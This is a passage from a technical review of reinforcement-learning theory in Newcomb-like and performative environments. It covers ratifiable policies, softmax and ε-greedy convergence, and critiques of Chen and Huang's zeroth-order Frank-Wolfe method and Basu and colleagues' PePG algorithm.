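The Q-learning target is r + γ max_b Q(s', b), which assumes the learner will next take the action with the highest estimate. The SARSA target is r + γ Q(s', a'), where a' is the action the learner actually takes next. In a bandit, both targets are r. If α is 1/n at the nth use of an action, the estimate is the average reward from that action so far.

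The learner also needs a rule for turning estimates into choices. An ε-greedy learner takes the action with the highest estimate with probability 1 − ε and divides the remaining ε equally among the others. A softmax learner takes each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where β is the temperature. With estimates of 6 and 5, it takes the action with the higher estimate 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 99.995% of the time at temperature 0.1.

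Learners usually lower ε or β over time, but doing it too fast ends exploration while some estimates are still wrong. *Convergence Results for Single-Step On-Policy Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (Singh, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2000) describes schedules that avoid this. The learner must keep trying every action forever, while the probability of choosing an action with the highest estimate goes to 1. Setting ε to c/n at the nth visit to a state, with c between 0 and 1, meets both conditions. A suitably scaled softmax temperature that falls like 1/ln n also meets them. Singh and colleagues prove that SARSA with such a schedule converges to an optimal policy in an ordinary Markov decision process.

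### Why a settled policy must be ratifiable

A policy π is strongly ratifiable if, in every state, it uses only actions with the highest action value under π itself:

π(a | s) > 0 only if q_π(a | s) = max_b q_π(b | s).

The term comes from philosophical decision theory, where ratificationists distinguish a decision from the act it selects and hold that a decision is rational only if its acts have the highest expected utility given that decision. Bell and colleagues treat the policy as the decision and the action drawn from it as the act.

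Their Theorem 2 states that a learner can converge only to a policy that is strongly ratifiable, at least in the states the learner visits infinitely often. The theorem assumes that the learner is greedy in the limit and that its estimates become accurate if its policy converges.

To see why, suppose the policy converges to some π. In a continuous process, the environment then converges to M(π), so the learner is in effect estimating action values in an ordinary Markov decision process. Its estimates approach the true values under π if it keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable rate. If an action's true value is δ below the best, its estimate eventually stays at least δ/2 below the highest estimate. A learner that is greedy in the limit takes that action with probability approaching zero, so π must give it probability zero.

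In Newcomb's problem this rules out one-boxing, because taking both boxes has the higher action value under a one-boxing policy. The argument applies to any method whose estimates are accurate in the limit, including a neural network, but it does not prove that the policy converges.

The conclusion is weaker if the learner stops exploring, because only its estimates for actions it still takes then have to become accurate. Under this condition, Theorem 5 shows that the limit is *weakly* ratifiable, meaning that all the actions the policy uses have the same action value, whatever the others would earn. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, because it uses only one action in each state. For example, a learner in Newcomb's problem might take both boxes once, happen to find the opaque box empty, and never take both again. It can then keep taking one box forever and earn 10 a round,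 because it never discovers that taking both would now earn 15.

Even weak ratifiability can exclude the best policy. In an example from Bell and colleagues, an agent chooses between two actions and takes the first with probability x. The first action gives a reward of 1 − 100(x − 1/2)² and the second gives −100(x − 1/2)², so both rewards fall sharply as x moves away from 1/2. The best policy has x = 0.505 and earns about 0.5 per round. But the first action always gives 1 more than the second, so no policy that uses both is even weakly ratifiable. The only strongly ratifiable policy always takes the first action and earns −24, so a learner that settles on it gets over 24 less per round than the best policy would. The payoffs are artificial, but they show that there is no general limit on how bad a ratifiable policy can be.

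### Death in Damascus and the Coordination Game

The learner can also converge to the best policy. In Death in Damascus, a puzzle the philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper made famous, a man in Damascus must decide whether to stay or flee to Aleppo. Death will come for him tomorrow and has already chosen a city by predicting his policy. The man dies if he and Death are in the same city.

Bell and colleagues make survival worth 10 and death worth 0. If the man stays with probability d, Death waits in Damascus with probability d. Staying then earns 10(1 − d) on average and fleeing earns 10d. When d is above 1/2, fleeing is better, and when it is below 1/2, staying is better. Only d = 1/2 makes the actions equally good, so uniform mixing is the only strongly ratifiable policy. It is also the optimal one, because the man's expected reward is

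d × 10(1 − d) + (1 − d) × 10d = 20d(1 − d),

which is highest at d = 1/2, where it equals 5. Always staying and always fleeing both earn 0. In an ordinary Markov decision process, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always optimal.

Every continuous Newcomb-like decision process has at least one strongly ratifiable policy (Theorem 3). For each policy π, the proof uses the set of policies that take only best actions in every state when the environment is held fixed at M(π). Any state-by-state mixture of two policies in this set also takes only best actions, so the set is convex. Convexity could fail if the requirement covered only the states a policy reaches, because a mixture of two policies can reach states where one of them acts badly. Continuity ensures that the sets do not jump as π changes. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some policy belongs to its own set, and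 such a policy is strongly ratifiable.

A ratifiable policy may not exist without continuity, just as a stable policy may not exist when the response is abrupt. For example, no policy is ratifiable if Death always goes to the city the man is more likely to choose, and goes to Damascus when both cities are equally likely.

Bell and colleagues also use an asymmetric version, in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If the policy goes to Aleppo with probability a, going there earns 5a + 10(1 − a) = 10 − 5a, and staying in Damascus earns 10a. The two are equal at a = 2/3, at about 6.67. The policy's expected reward, 20a − 15a², is also highest at 2/3, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is again the best one.

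The Coordination Game has three strongly ratifiable policies with different expected payoffs. The agent plays against an opponent who draws an action from the same policy. They each get 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If the policy chooses a with probability x, then a earns 2x on average and b earns 1 − x. The first ratifiable policy always chooses a and earns 2. The second always chooses b and earns 1, and it is ratifiable because choosing a against an opponent who always chooses b would earn nothing. The third chooses a with probability 1/3, where the two actions tie, and earns only 2/3.

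That last number is the lowest expected reward any policy can earn in this game, since 2x² + (1 − x)² has its minimum at x = 1/3. A learner is unlikely to stay there, because a small shift towards either action makes that action more rewarding. Always choosing b is more worrying, because it earns half of what the agent could get and occasional exploration only confirms that a gives no reward.

An agent that compares whole policies does not have this difficulty. The agent in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* calculates the expected reward of each policy on a list and picks the best. It chose optimally in the Coordination Game and in both versions of Death in Damascus, including where the best policy randomizes. But it knew all the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn, whereas the value-based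 learners start without any of this information.

### How fast a softmax learner can cool

Theorem 2 leaves open whether a learner reaches the ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues tested this with softmax learners in asymmetric Death in Damascus. They avoided the symmetric version because its ratifiable policy is to mix uniformly. A softmax learner at a high temperature mixes almost uniformly whatever it has learned, so it would appear to have converged there even if it had learned nothing.

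The temperature in round n was 1/n^k, so a larger exponent k means faster cooling. They ran 20,000 learners for each value of k that was a multiple of 0.025, and 510,000 for each multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55. They counted a run as converged if its estimate for Aleppo was at least 5.5 after 5,000 iterations. The estimate should be near 6.67 at the ratifiable policy and near 5 if the learner always goes to Aleppo. This test is lenient, since a steady policy of going to Aleppo 90% of the time would also produce an estimate of 5.5.

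The learners converged reliably if they cooled slowly enough. The curve of convergence probability against k has a kink at k = 0.5. Bell and colleagues ran extra learners around that point and concluded that the kink is real, but they did not explain it.

Fast cooling causes trouble in general because a tiny error in an estimate can then turn a mixed policy into a nearly deterministic one. A softmax learner goes to Aleppo two thirds of the time only if its estimate for Aleppo is higher by exactly β ln 2. After 5,000 rounds with k = 0.3, the temperature β is about 0.08 and the required difference is about 0.05. With k = 1, the required difference is only about 0.00014.

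A learner can also stop going to Damascus. With any positive k, the temperature eventually falls faster than the logarithmic schedule of Singh and colleagues. If bad luck leaves the estimate for Damascus well below the one for Aleppo, the learner may try Damascus only a few more times, or never again. Theorem 2 then no longer applies. Always going to Aleppo is weakly ratifiable, as Theorem 5 requires, and the learner can keep going there and earning 5, although a single trip to Damascus would now earn 10.

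### Learners that never settle

An ε-greedy learner that keeps exploring cannot converge in Death in Damascus. The only policy it could converge to is a fair coin flip between the two cities, but when ε is small it always gives one city probability 1 − ε. Death reads this policy and usually goes to the same city, so the learner lowers its value estimate for that city until it switches to the other, where the same thing happens.

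This gives the learner an expected reward of only 20ε(1 − ε) in each round, whichever city has the higher estimate. With ε = 0.01 that is about 0.2, compared with 5 for the coin flip. The reward is low because Death responds to the probabilities in the current round, which are far from even. The learner may well still spend half its rounds in each city, so someone who only counted its trips might wrongly conclude that it had found the optimal policy.

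Softmax learners can mix evenly, so one might expect them always to find the ratifiable policy if they cool slowly enough. Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem to show that this is false. It has three actions with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. As long as each probability is at least 1/4, action i has an expected reward of

p_{i+1} + K p_i, where K = 4 · 13³ · (p₁ − 1/4)(p₂ − 1/4)(p₃ − 1/4),

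and action 1 counts as the one after action 3. If any probability is below 1/4, the second term disappears and action i earns just p_{i+1}.

Uniform mixing is the only strongly ratifiable policy. But near it K is about 5, so an action yields more reward when the policy already favours it. At probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, the three actions yield about 2.05, 1.94 and 1.92. The learner therefore shifts further towards the first action, away from uniform mixing. Once a probability has fallen below 1/4, the learner keeps switching actions because the best action depends on which one it mostly plays. Action 3 yields the most when it mostly plays action 1, action 2 when it mostly plays action 3, and action 1 when it mostly plays action 2.

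Theorem 6 establishes that such a learner almost surely never converges. For the policy to approach uniform mixing, the differences between the three estimates would have to shrink to zero. Let e be the gap between the highest and lowest probabilities in the policy. Close to uniform mixing, the most likely action earns at least 3e more than the least likely one, which tends to widen the difference between their estimates. The other two pairs can each offset this by at most e, leaving a net push of at least e away from equality. Averaging pulls the estimates back together, but only in proportion to their current differences. As a softmax learner cools, those differences become negligible compared with e, so the outward push wins. (The theorem also assumes that the learner keeps exploring and uses the same learning rate for every action.)

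The learner loses a lot by being driven away from uniform mixing, which is the best policy in the Repellor Problem and the only ratifiable one. Uniform mixing earns about 2.03, while any policy that gives some action a probability below 1/4 earns less than 1/3.

In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, by contrast, a learner is better off not converging. The opponent picks each action with the same probability as the agent. A win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10. Uniform mixing is again the only strongly ratifiable policy, but it earns an average of (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3 per round, the lowest of any policy. Always playing rock earns 0, since every round is a draw, but it isn't ratifiable, because paper would beat the opponent's rock.

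Bell and colleagues conjecture that slowly cooling softmax learners do not converge in this game. They have no proof, but they show five runs that fit the conjecture. In five more runs, ε-greedy learners with ε = 0.01 switched between actions in cycles that kept getting longer. Such a learner loses only about 0.09 a round on average, because it nearly always plays the same action as its opponent.

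Research on learning in games supports the conjecture. In 1964 Lloyd Shapley found a game in which players who respond to each other's past behaviour cycle forever instead of reaching the game's only equilibrium. Later researchers found the same cycle under many other learning rules, as *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* (2026) recounts. *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria* (Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins, 2009) studies a class of games that includes loss-averse rock-paper-scissors. Players from a large population meet at random, and each plays a best reply to earlier opponents' moves. If draws are worth 0 and the mixed equilibrium has a negative payoff, the equilibrium is unstable and play goes into a cycle. Here the equilibrium payoff is −3. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors it is 0, and the equilibrium is stable.

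When players give all past rounds equal weight, the cycles slow down and the average frequencies never settle. The ε-greedy learners of Bell and colleagues also averaged over their whole history, and their cycles lengthened in the same way. But the players in Benaïm and colleagues' model work out their best reply from what opponents did, while a value-based learner sees only the rewards of actions it has taken, so the result makes the conjecture more plausible but doesn't prove it.

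When players give more weight to recent rounds, they still cycle, but at a steady speed, so the long-run frequencies converge. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, each move's frequency would be about a third, by symmetry, although the players never come close to mixing evenly. Benaïm and colleagues use this to explain pricing experiments in which average prices looked like equilibrium prices while prices from round to round clearly cycled. They also find that players earn more on the cycle than at the unstable equilibrium.

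### Limits on action frequencies

If the policy doesn't converge, the share of rounds in which the learner takes each action may still converge. Bell and colleagues prove three conditions on these shares for bandits. They assume that exploration fades out, so in almost every round the learner is nearly certain to take one particular action. An ε-greedy learner with a shrinking ε behaves like this. Here, q_a(b) denotes the expected reward of action b when the policy always takes a.

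By Theorem 7, all the actions that the learner keeps taking for a positive share of the time must have the same value of q_a(a), the reward an action earns when the policy always takes it. The learner takes such an action mostly when its policy is almost certain to do so, so its estimate of the action's value approaches q_a(a). If these values differed, the learner would eventually stop choosing the lower-valued action. In Newcomb's problem the values are 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, so the learner cannot permanently divide its time between them. In Death in Damascus both values are 0, so it can divide its time between the cities.

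Theorem 8 adds that if several actions keep a positive share, then for each such action a there must be another action b with q_a(b) at least as high as q_a(a). Otherwise the learner could take a forever, since every alternative it explored would look worse. In a Coordination Game where agreeing on either action gives a reward of 1, Theorem 7 would allow the learner to alternate between the two actions. Theorem 8 rules this out because, whichever action the learner is playing, the other gives a reward of 0.

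These conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Loss-averse rock-paper-scissors meets both when all three actions keep a positive share, but Bell and colleagues believe that an ε-greedy learner's shares never settle there. They plotted the direction in which the shares would move from each starting point and found no attracting point.

Theorem 9 concerns an action b that the learner keeps trying but whose share goes to zero. Let U be the common value from Theorem 7, and suppose that almost all of the learner's exploration of b happens while it is playing one of its frequent actions. Then b earns no more than U alongside one of the frequent actions, or less than U when the policy always takes b, or both. Otherwise the estimate for b would end up above U, and the learner would take b more often.

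Under the second possibility, a learner in Newcomb's problem can switch back and forth between taking one box and taking both. Suppose an ε-greedy learner averages its past rewards and has so far mostly taken one box, so its estimate for one-boxing is close to 10. When it explores by taking both boxes, it gets 15, and after enough of these trials its estimate for two-boxing rises above 10 and it switches to two-boxing. The predictor reads the new policy and leaves the opaque box empty, so taking both boxes now pays 5. Each reward of 5 offsets one of 15, so the estimate soon falls below 10 and the learner goes back to one box.

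With a small ε, this learner takes both boxes in about a fraction 2ε of rounds. As ε goes to zero, its average reward approaches 10, the most that any policy can earn. It avoids the ratifiable policy's reward of 5 because its policy never converges and keeps switching to two-boxing for a round or so. If the same learner starts out taking both boxes, it almost always finds an empty box when it explores one-boxing, so it keeps taking both and earns about 5.

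## The case for the best policy once the response is counted

Once the environment has settled, a developer who deploys π earns V(π; π). Stability compares this with V(π'; π), the reward a rival policy π' would earn in the environment that π produces, even though deploying π' would change that environment. Chen and Huang, like Basu and colleagues, therefore treat V(π; π), the performative value, as the real goal. Chen and Huang say earlier researchers settled for stability as an approximation because the real goal looked too hard. Basu and colleagues think stable policies matter only in very specific applications.

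The bank's lending affects its future applicants' credit scores, so Basu and colleagues have it pick the lending threshold that earns the most from the applicants whom that threshold eventually produces, rather than from today's applicants. Retraining would at best find a threshold that suits the applicants it produces, but a different threshold might have produced applicants who repay more often.

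Chen and Huang add that optimality need not require much stronger assumptions than stability. The theorems on repeated retraining require a strong penalty and an environment that responds gradually. Chen and Huang prove convergence to a performatively optimal policy under a similar condition, though they also need the response to be smooth. A developer who has accepted such a penalty to make retraining converge might as well aim for the optimum.

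### Two effects of changing a policy

A small change in the policy affects V(π; π) through both the agent's actions and the environment's response. In Newcomb's problem, where V(p; p') = 10p' + 5(1 − p), the change in the agent's actions contributes a slope of −5 and the change in the predictor's response contributes +10. The slope of the performative value is the sum, +5, so a learner that follows it ends up taking one box, while a learner that follows only the first slope ends up taking both.

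Basu and colleagues prove a version of this for changes of any size, which they call the performative performance difference lemma. It starts from the identity

V(π; π) − V(π'; π') = [V(π; π') − V(π'; π')] + [V(π; π) − V(π; π')].

The first bracket is the gain from following π in the old environment, and the second is the gain from then replacing the old environment with the new one. For a switch from one-boxing to two-boxing, the first is 15 − 10 = 5 and the second is 5 − 15 = −10. Retraining accounts for only the first bracket, so it makes the switch, for a net loss of 5.

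The two effects can also balance. In Mandal and colleagues' two-action example, the value of playing a with probability θ in the environment induced by θ' is 1/2 + εθ'(1 − 2θ). When θ' = θ, the change in action contributes −2εθ to the slope of the value, and the environment's response contributes ε(1 − 2θ). These cancel at θ = 1/4, the performatively optimal policy. Retraining without a penalty accounts only for the first contribution, which is negative whenever θ is above zero, so the retrained policy stops playing a.

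### Estimating the slope from deployments

A developer usually can't calculate the environment's part of the slope, because that would require knowing how people would respond to a slightly different policy. But they can measure the sum by deploying slightly different policies and seeing what each one earns. Chen and Huang's algorithm, zeroth-order Frank-Wolfe, works this way. "Zeroth-order" means that it uses only values and no derivatives, and Frank-Wolfe is a standard optimization method that repeatedly moves part of the way towards a corner of the permitted region. With S states and A actions, each round has five steps:

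1. Draw N random directions u in which to change the policy. Each has length 1, and its changes add up to zero in every state, so that the probabilities still add up to 1.
2. For each direction, estimate the values of π + δu and π − δu, where δ is a small number. Each policy acts in the environment that it induces itself.
3. Estimate the gradient (the list of slopes, one for each action in each state) by averaging S(A − 1)/(2δ) × [V(π + δu) − V(π − δu)] × u over the N directions.
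4. Find the action with the highest estimated slope in each state. Form a target policy that gives every other action a small minimum probability Δ and gives this action the rest.
5. Move the current policy a fraction β of the way to the target.

In Newcomb's problem there is only one direction to try. Suppose the agent currently one-boxes with probability 0.5 and tests 0.49 and 0.51. The result depends on whether the predictor gets to respond to the tests:

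| Environment | Value of p = 0.49 | Value of p = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|
| Held fixed at p' = 0.5 | 7.55 | 7.45 |
| Induced by the tested policy | 7.45 | 7.55 |

Zeroth-order Frank-Wolfe uses the second row, so it moves towards one-boxing. With Δ = 0.02 and β = 0.1, the next policy one-boxes with probability 0.548, which rises to about 0.92 after 20 rounds. The algorithm doesn't need a description of the predictor, but someone has to deploy every test policy and wait for the response.

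Chen and Huang also add an entropy bonus to the reward to encourage randomizing. Taking action a in state s earns an extra −λ log π(a | s), so rarer actions earn a larger bonus. This makes the slope grow without limit as any probability approaches zero, which would spoil the estimates. The minimum probability Δ keeps the search away from zero and leaves room for the perturbations. Chen and Huang prove that every *stationary* policy, one that no small change would improve to first order, gives each action a probability of at least π_min, which is positive. Setting Δ below π_min therefore excludes no stationary policy.

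### When no small improvement means no improvement

Following the slope can still lead to a bad policy. In the Coordination Game, where agreeing on a pays 2 and agreeing on b pays 1, a policy that chooses a with probability p has the performative value

V(p; p) = 2p² + (1 − p)²,

and the slope is 6p − 2. From any start below 1/3 the slope is negative, so the search moves to p = 0 and stays there, earning 1 when it could earn 2.

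Counting the opponent's response doubles the slope here but doesn't change its sign anywhere. Acting differently contributes a slope of 3p − 1, and the response contributes the same amount, so the full slope is twice the one that a stability-seeking learner follows. A search that takes small steps still stays at p = 0, because leaving would lower the reward, which wouldn't recover until p was well past 1/3.

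A penalty can remove the trap. Subtract (λ/2)(p² + (1 − p)²), the same quadratic penalty as in repeated retraining with the discount factor at zero. The slope becomes

2(3 − λ)p + λ − 2.

This slope equals λ − 2 at p = 0 and 4 − λ at p = 1. For λ between 2 and 4 it is positive for every p, so the search reaches p = 1 from any start. Between 3 and 4 the penalized objective is also concave, meaning that its slope never increases. The penalty does not make the final policy worse in this range because it is λ/2 both for always choosing a and for always choosing b. It is smaller for mixtures of the two, which removes the dip in the objective between them. When λ is above 4, the best policy for the penalized objective is a mixture, with p = 3/4 at λ = 5.

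Chen and Huang's first theorem generalizes this to many states. It is called a gradient-dominance theorem because the slope at one policy limits how much better any other policy can be. With the entropy bonus counted in V, every pair of policies satisfies

V(π₁; π₁) ≤ V(π₀; π₀) + (1/D) G(π₀) − (μ/2)‖π₁ − π₀‖².

G(π₀) is the largest gain from moving to another policy, as estimated from the slope at π₀. It is zero at a stationary policy. If μ ≥ 0, no π₁ can have a higher value than a stationary policy, so a stationary policy is performatively optimal. If μ < 0, a better policy may exist, but by the theorem its value is higher by at most |μ|S.

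The constant D comes from the assumption that, under every policy and every allowed transition function, the agent spends at least a fraction D of its discounted time in each state. If a car never takes a certain bridge, its rewards don't depend on how it would drive there. The slope for those choices is therefore zero, and the car could drive terribly on the bridge without any small change to its policy revealing it. Random starting states can satisfy the assumption. For example, if there are ten states and every episode starts in one drawn uniformly, D is at least 0.01 at γ = 0.9.

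The constant μ weighs the bonus against the environment's response:

μ = Dλ/(1 − γ) − [6γS(1 + λ log A) / (D(1 − γ)³)] × [ε_p(√A + γε_p√S) + σ_p(1 − γ)] − [σ_r(1 − γ) + 4ε_r(√A + ε_p√S)] / (D²(1 − γ)²).

As before, ε_p and ε_r bound how fast the transitions and rewards change with the policy, but Chen and Huang measure the policy's change by its action probabilities instead of its occupancies. The new constants σ_p and σ_r bound how fast those rates vary with the policy, so the response cannot have kinks.

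The three terms follow the steps of the proof, which starts by averaging the occupancy measures of two policies. In a fixed environment, this average is the occupancy measure of some policy. That policy's expected reward is the average of the two rewards, and its entropy bonus is at least the average of the two bonuses, which gives the first term. When transitions depend on the policy, the averaged occupancy measure may not be achievable, and the second term bounds the resulting loss. The third term bounds the loss from changing rewards. If the gain is at least as large as the two losses combined, moving a little way from π₀ towards a better policy is always an improvement, so there can be no trap.

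The Coordination Game has one state, so D = 1, and as γ goes to zero the condition μ ≥ 0 becomes λ ≥ 4ε_r√2, or about 8.9. But an entropy bonus with λ of about 0.65 is enough to remove the trap. At λ = 8.9, the best policy for the regularized objective chooses action a only about 53% of the time and earns 0.79 before the bonus, less than the 1 it would have earned in the trap. The theorem guarantees the optimum of the regularized problem, which is not useful here because that optimum is worse than the trap.

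### The number of evaluations

Under these assumptions, Chen and Huang prove that with high probability their algorithm finds a policy within ε of the regularized optimum. It needs on the order of ε^−2 rounds and, up to a logarithmic factor, ε^−2 directions in each round, for a total of about ε^−4 policy evaluations. Halving ε therefore takes about sixteen times as many evaluations, and each must be four times as accurate. The algorithm returns the policy with the smallest estimated room for improvement, rather than the last one.

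This is the first polynomial bound for finding a performatively optimal policy, but it is polynomial in 1/ε, and the other constants can be enormous. The number of evaluations in the proof grows with the inverse cube of π_min. For a fixed environment, the proof gives a π_min of e^(−C/λ)/A, where C = 1 + γ(1 + λ log A)/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.95, λ = 0.5 and four actions, π_min is about 4 × 10^−30. Chen and Huang used these settings in a simulation and simply set Δ to 0.001.

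### The simulation

The simulated environment has five states and four actions. The reward for an action equals the probability that the policy gives it, r_π(s, a) = π(a | s), and the transition probabilities depend on the policy too:

P_π(s' | s, a) is proportional to π(a | s) + π(a | s') + 1.

Chen and Huang ran their algorithm, zeroth-order Frank-Wolfe, for 401 rounds with N = 1,000, β = 0.01 and δ = 0.0001, which comes to 802,000 evaluations. They compared it with repeated retraining, starting both methods from the uniform policy, which takes each action a quarter of the time. Retraining stayed there because the uniform policy is stable, while zeroth-order Frank-Wolfe reached a higher performative value, with and without the entropy bonus.

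Under the uniform policy, every action gives a reward of 1/4, so the discounted return is 0.25/(1 − 0.95) = 5. A policy that always takes the same action gets a reward of 1 at every step, for a return of 20. The comparison therefore started from the policy with the lowest possible return, and retraining stayed there.

But the theorem doesn't explain this success. In this environment ε_r = 1, and D can be at most 1/5 because the shares of the five states add up to 1. The last term of μ is then at least 80,000, while the first is at most 2. Raising λ doesn't help, since the second term grows with λ much faster than the first. Because μ is so far below zero, the theorem allows a stationary policy to fall short of the optimum by 400,000, even though no policy can have a regularized value above 34.

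The uniform policy is a stationary point of the performative value, but it isn't optimal. All actions have the same slope there, and all states have the same value, so no small change improves the performative value to first order. The algorithm left the uniform policy because it always moves the same fraction β towards the action with the highest estimated slope, however small the estimate. Ordinary gradient ascent would hardly have moved, because its steps shrink with the slope. The simulation therefore demonstrates a useful feature of the Frank-Wolfe step more than the benefit of counting the response.

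The other result is also not entirely due to the goal of stability. Without the bonus, always taking the same action is both stable and optimal, because that action earns a reward of 1 in the environment the policy induces and the other actions earn 0. With λ = 0.5, retraining would move away even from this policy. The probability of the favoured action would fall from 1 to 0.71, 0.53, 0.41, 0.34 and on towards 0.25, because each best reply shifts some probability to the other actions to collect the bonus, which lowers the favoured action's reward in the next round. Zeroth-order Frank-Wolfe accounts for that loss before it updates the policy.

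### The performative policy gradient

Basu and colleagues calculate the slope instead of measuring it with test policies. Their algorithm, PePG, is a policy gradient method. It describes the policy by adjustable parameters θ and repeatedly changes θ in the direction that raises the value V(π; π).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the gradient depends on the advantage, Adv(s, a), which is the action value minus the average value in that state. Actions with a positive advantage should become more likely. When the environment responds to the policy, the gradient has two more terms:

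∇V(π; π) = E Σ γ^t [ Adv(s_t, a_t) ∇log π(a_t | s_t) + γV(s_{t+1}) ∇log P_π(s_{t+1} | s_t, a_t) + ∇r_π(s_t, a_t) ].

The first term measures the effect of acting differently. The second is positive when the environment responds to a policy change by making transitions to valuable states more likely, and the third is positive when it responds with higher rewards. In Newcomb's problem, with p itself as the parameter, the first term is −5, the third is +10, and the second is zero because there are no transitions.

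This formula differs in one place from the theorem as Basu and colleagues state it: they multiply the transition term by the advantage Adv(s_t, a_t) instead of γV(s_{t+1}). The advantage doesn't depend on the next state, so their term would always average to zero. Suppose a change in θ makes an action lead one percentage point more often to a state worth 10 and one point less often to a state worth 0. With γ = 0.9, this adds 0.09 to the action's value, but multiplying both changes by the same advantage and adding them gives zero. Chen and Huang's formula for the effect of a transition probability includes the value of the next state. PePG estimates the advantage from the rewards that followed, which depend on the next state, so the mistake may affect only the statement of the theorem.

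The extra terms require the derivatives of P_π and r_π, which logs from one deployed policy don't contain. Basu and colleagues compute them by assuming a form for the environment. In their main case, the policy is a softmax, with π(a | s) proportional to exp(θ_{s,a}). The environment, which they call exponential-family, moves to s' with probability proportional to exp(θ_{s',a} ψ(s')) and gives a reward of ξθ_{s,a}, clipped to [−R_max, R_max]. PePG takes the function ψ and the number ξ as known inputs.

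This is a strange way to model a response to a policy, because the environment responds to the parameters θ rather than the action probabilities. Adding the same positive number to every θ in a state leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises the reward of every action, up to the cutoff. With two actions, θ = (0, 0) and θ = (5, 5) both describe a coin flip, yet each action's reward is 5ξ higher under the second. A learner can therefore increase its reward without changing its behavior. People who meet a car on the road couldn't respond in this way, since they see only how it drives.

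### How close to optimal

Basu and colleagues describe PePG as converging to performatively optimal policies, but their theorems leave an error that doesn't shrink with more training. For exponential-family environments, they prove that after enough rounds the best policy found so far is within

ε + O(R_max/(1 − γ))

of the optimum. Rewards lie between −R_max and R_max, so no policy can be worth more than R_max/(1 − γ). Any policy whose value isn't negative is therefore already within R_max/(1 − γ) of the optimum, before any training. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, values run from −10 to 10, and the remaining error is 10. An agent that did nothing and earned nothing would qualify.

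Their more general theorem covers any environment that responds smoothly, and there the remaining error does depend on the response. The proof bounds it, up to a constant factor, by

(1 + Cov)(L_r + L_P R_max)/(1 − γ)².

L_r and L_P are the sensitivities of the rewards and transitions, and Cov, which is at least 1, measures how much more often the optimal policy visits some state-action pair than the learner's policy does. At γ = 0.9 with R_max = 1, the error is at least 200(L_r + L_P). This improves on the guarantee that any policy of value zero satisfies only if the sensitivities add up to less than 0.05. Basu and colleagues acknowledge the remaining error and suspect that some such error may be inherent in performative reinforcement learning. Chen and Huang's theorem has no such error when μ ≥ 0, so the error can't be inherent in every case.

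Basu and colleagues also compare their error with earlier bounds for stable policies, which contain higher powers of 1/(1 − γ). This comparison leaves out how sensitive the environment is to the deployed policy. Mandal and colleagues' bound on the shortfall of a stable policy goes to zero as the environment stops responding, but the R_max/(1 − γ) term in Basu and colleagues' error remains.

In the abstract listed for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Basu and colleagues wrongly describe performatively optimal policies as ones that "remain optimal under the distribution shifts induced by themselves". That defines a stable policy, which in Newcomb's problem is two-boxing. The paper's formal definition, a policy that maximizes V(π; π), is correct, and the algorithm follows it.

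### The gridworld result

Basu and colleagues tested PePG on an 8 × 8 version of Mandal and colleagues' gridworld, with one follower who can override the learner's moves. They compared PePG with the finite-sample version of repeated retraining and with Rank and colleagues' mixed delayed retraining. Each method ran for 1,000 iterations with 20 random seeds, using γ = 0.9 and 100 trajectories per iteration.

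PePG reached a value of about 18, and its entropy-regularized version reached about 11. Repeated retraining stayed near 0, and mixed delayed retraining didn't improve notably either. PePG also took less time per iteration, at 11.7 seconds compared with 13.0 for repeated retraining and 24.3 for the mixed method. The original gridworld experiments did not include such a comparison.

These values are hard to reconcile with the rewards described, though. A discounted value of 18 at γ = 0.9 requires an average reward of 1.8 per step. Basu and colleagues list only costs for the grid, from 0.01 for an ordinary cell to 0.5 for a hazard. In Mandal and colleagues' version, reaching the goal earns 1, but even a reward of 1 at every step would add up to only 10. The entropy bonus could account for the regularized version's 11, but the 18 belongs to the version without a bonus. Either the plotted value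 isn't the discounted return or the rewards weren't the ones described. The ranking of the methods may still be right, but the size of the gap isn't reliable.

The methods differed in their regularization as well as their goal. The retraining methods used a quadratic penalty on occupancies with λ = 0.1, while regularized PePG used an entropy bonus with λ = 2. Basu and colleagues chose λ = 2 after testing four settings for 100 iterations each. Regularized PePG ended at a value of about 0.05 with λ = 2, and between −0.01 and 0 with the smaller settings. In another 100-iteration test, the largest of three learning rates reached the highest value, about 4, but its results varied much more between runs.

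PePG's occupancy measure kept changing by about 0.01 per iteration throughout the experiment, while for repeated retraining the change stayed below 10^−14. Basu and colleagues take this to mean that optimality-seeking methods benefit from continuing to vary their policy. It also means that the experiment doesn't show PePG converging. The follower responds to the learner by a softmax over its own estimated action values, which isn't an exponential-family response, so the derivatives that PePG computes from ψ and ξ can only approximate the real ones. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement comes from counting the response.

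### An abrupt response

Mandal, who defends stability, calls performative optimality "a stronger and specialised target" and objects that both convergence results depend on regularity conditions. Mixtures of policies, by contrast, can reach local stability no matter how the environment responds. Chen and Huang could fairly reply that the earlier retraining theorems needed similar conditions, but that reply would not apply to the newer results on mixtures.

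The conditions do matter when a response is abrupt. Suppose Newcomb's predictor fills the opaque box whenever the agent's probability of one-boxing is at least 1/2. The best policy is to flip a fair coin, which earns 10 + 2.5 = 12.5. But the slope of the performative value is −5 everywhere except at the threshold. A search that starts at 0.3 and tests 0.29 and 0.31 finds that less one-boxing pays more, so it continues down to two-boxing. A search that starts above 1/2 moves down towards the best policy. But if its steps are longer than its perturbations, it can cross the threshold without ever comparing policies on either side, and then it also continues to two-boxing.

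Stability doesn't help the agent here either, because two-boxing is still the only stable policy. Retraining reaches it in one round from any starting policy and earns 5. To find the coin flip, a developer would have to try policies far from the current one or know in advance that the predictor has a threshold.

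## Choosing actions or choosing policies in Newcomb's problem

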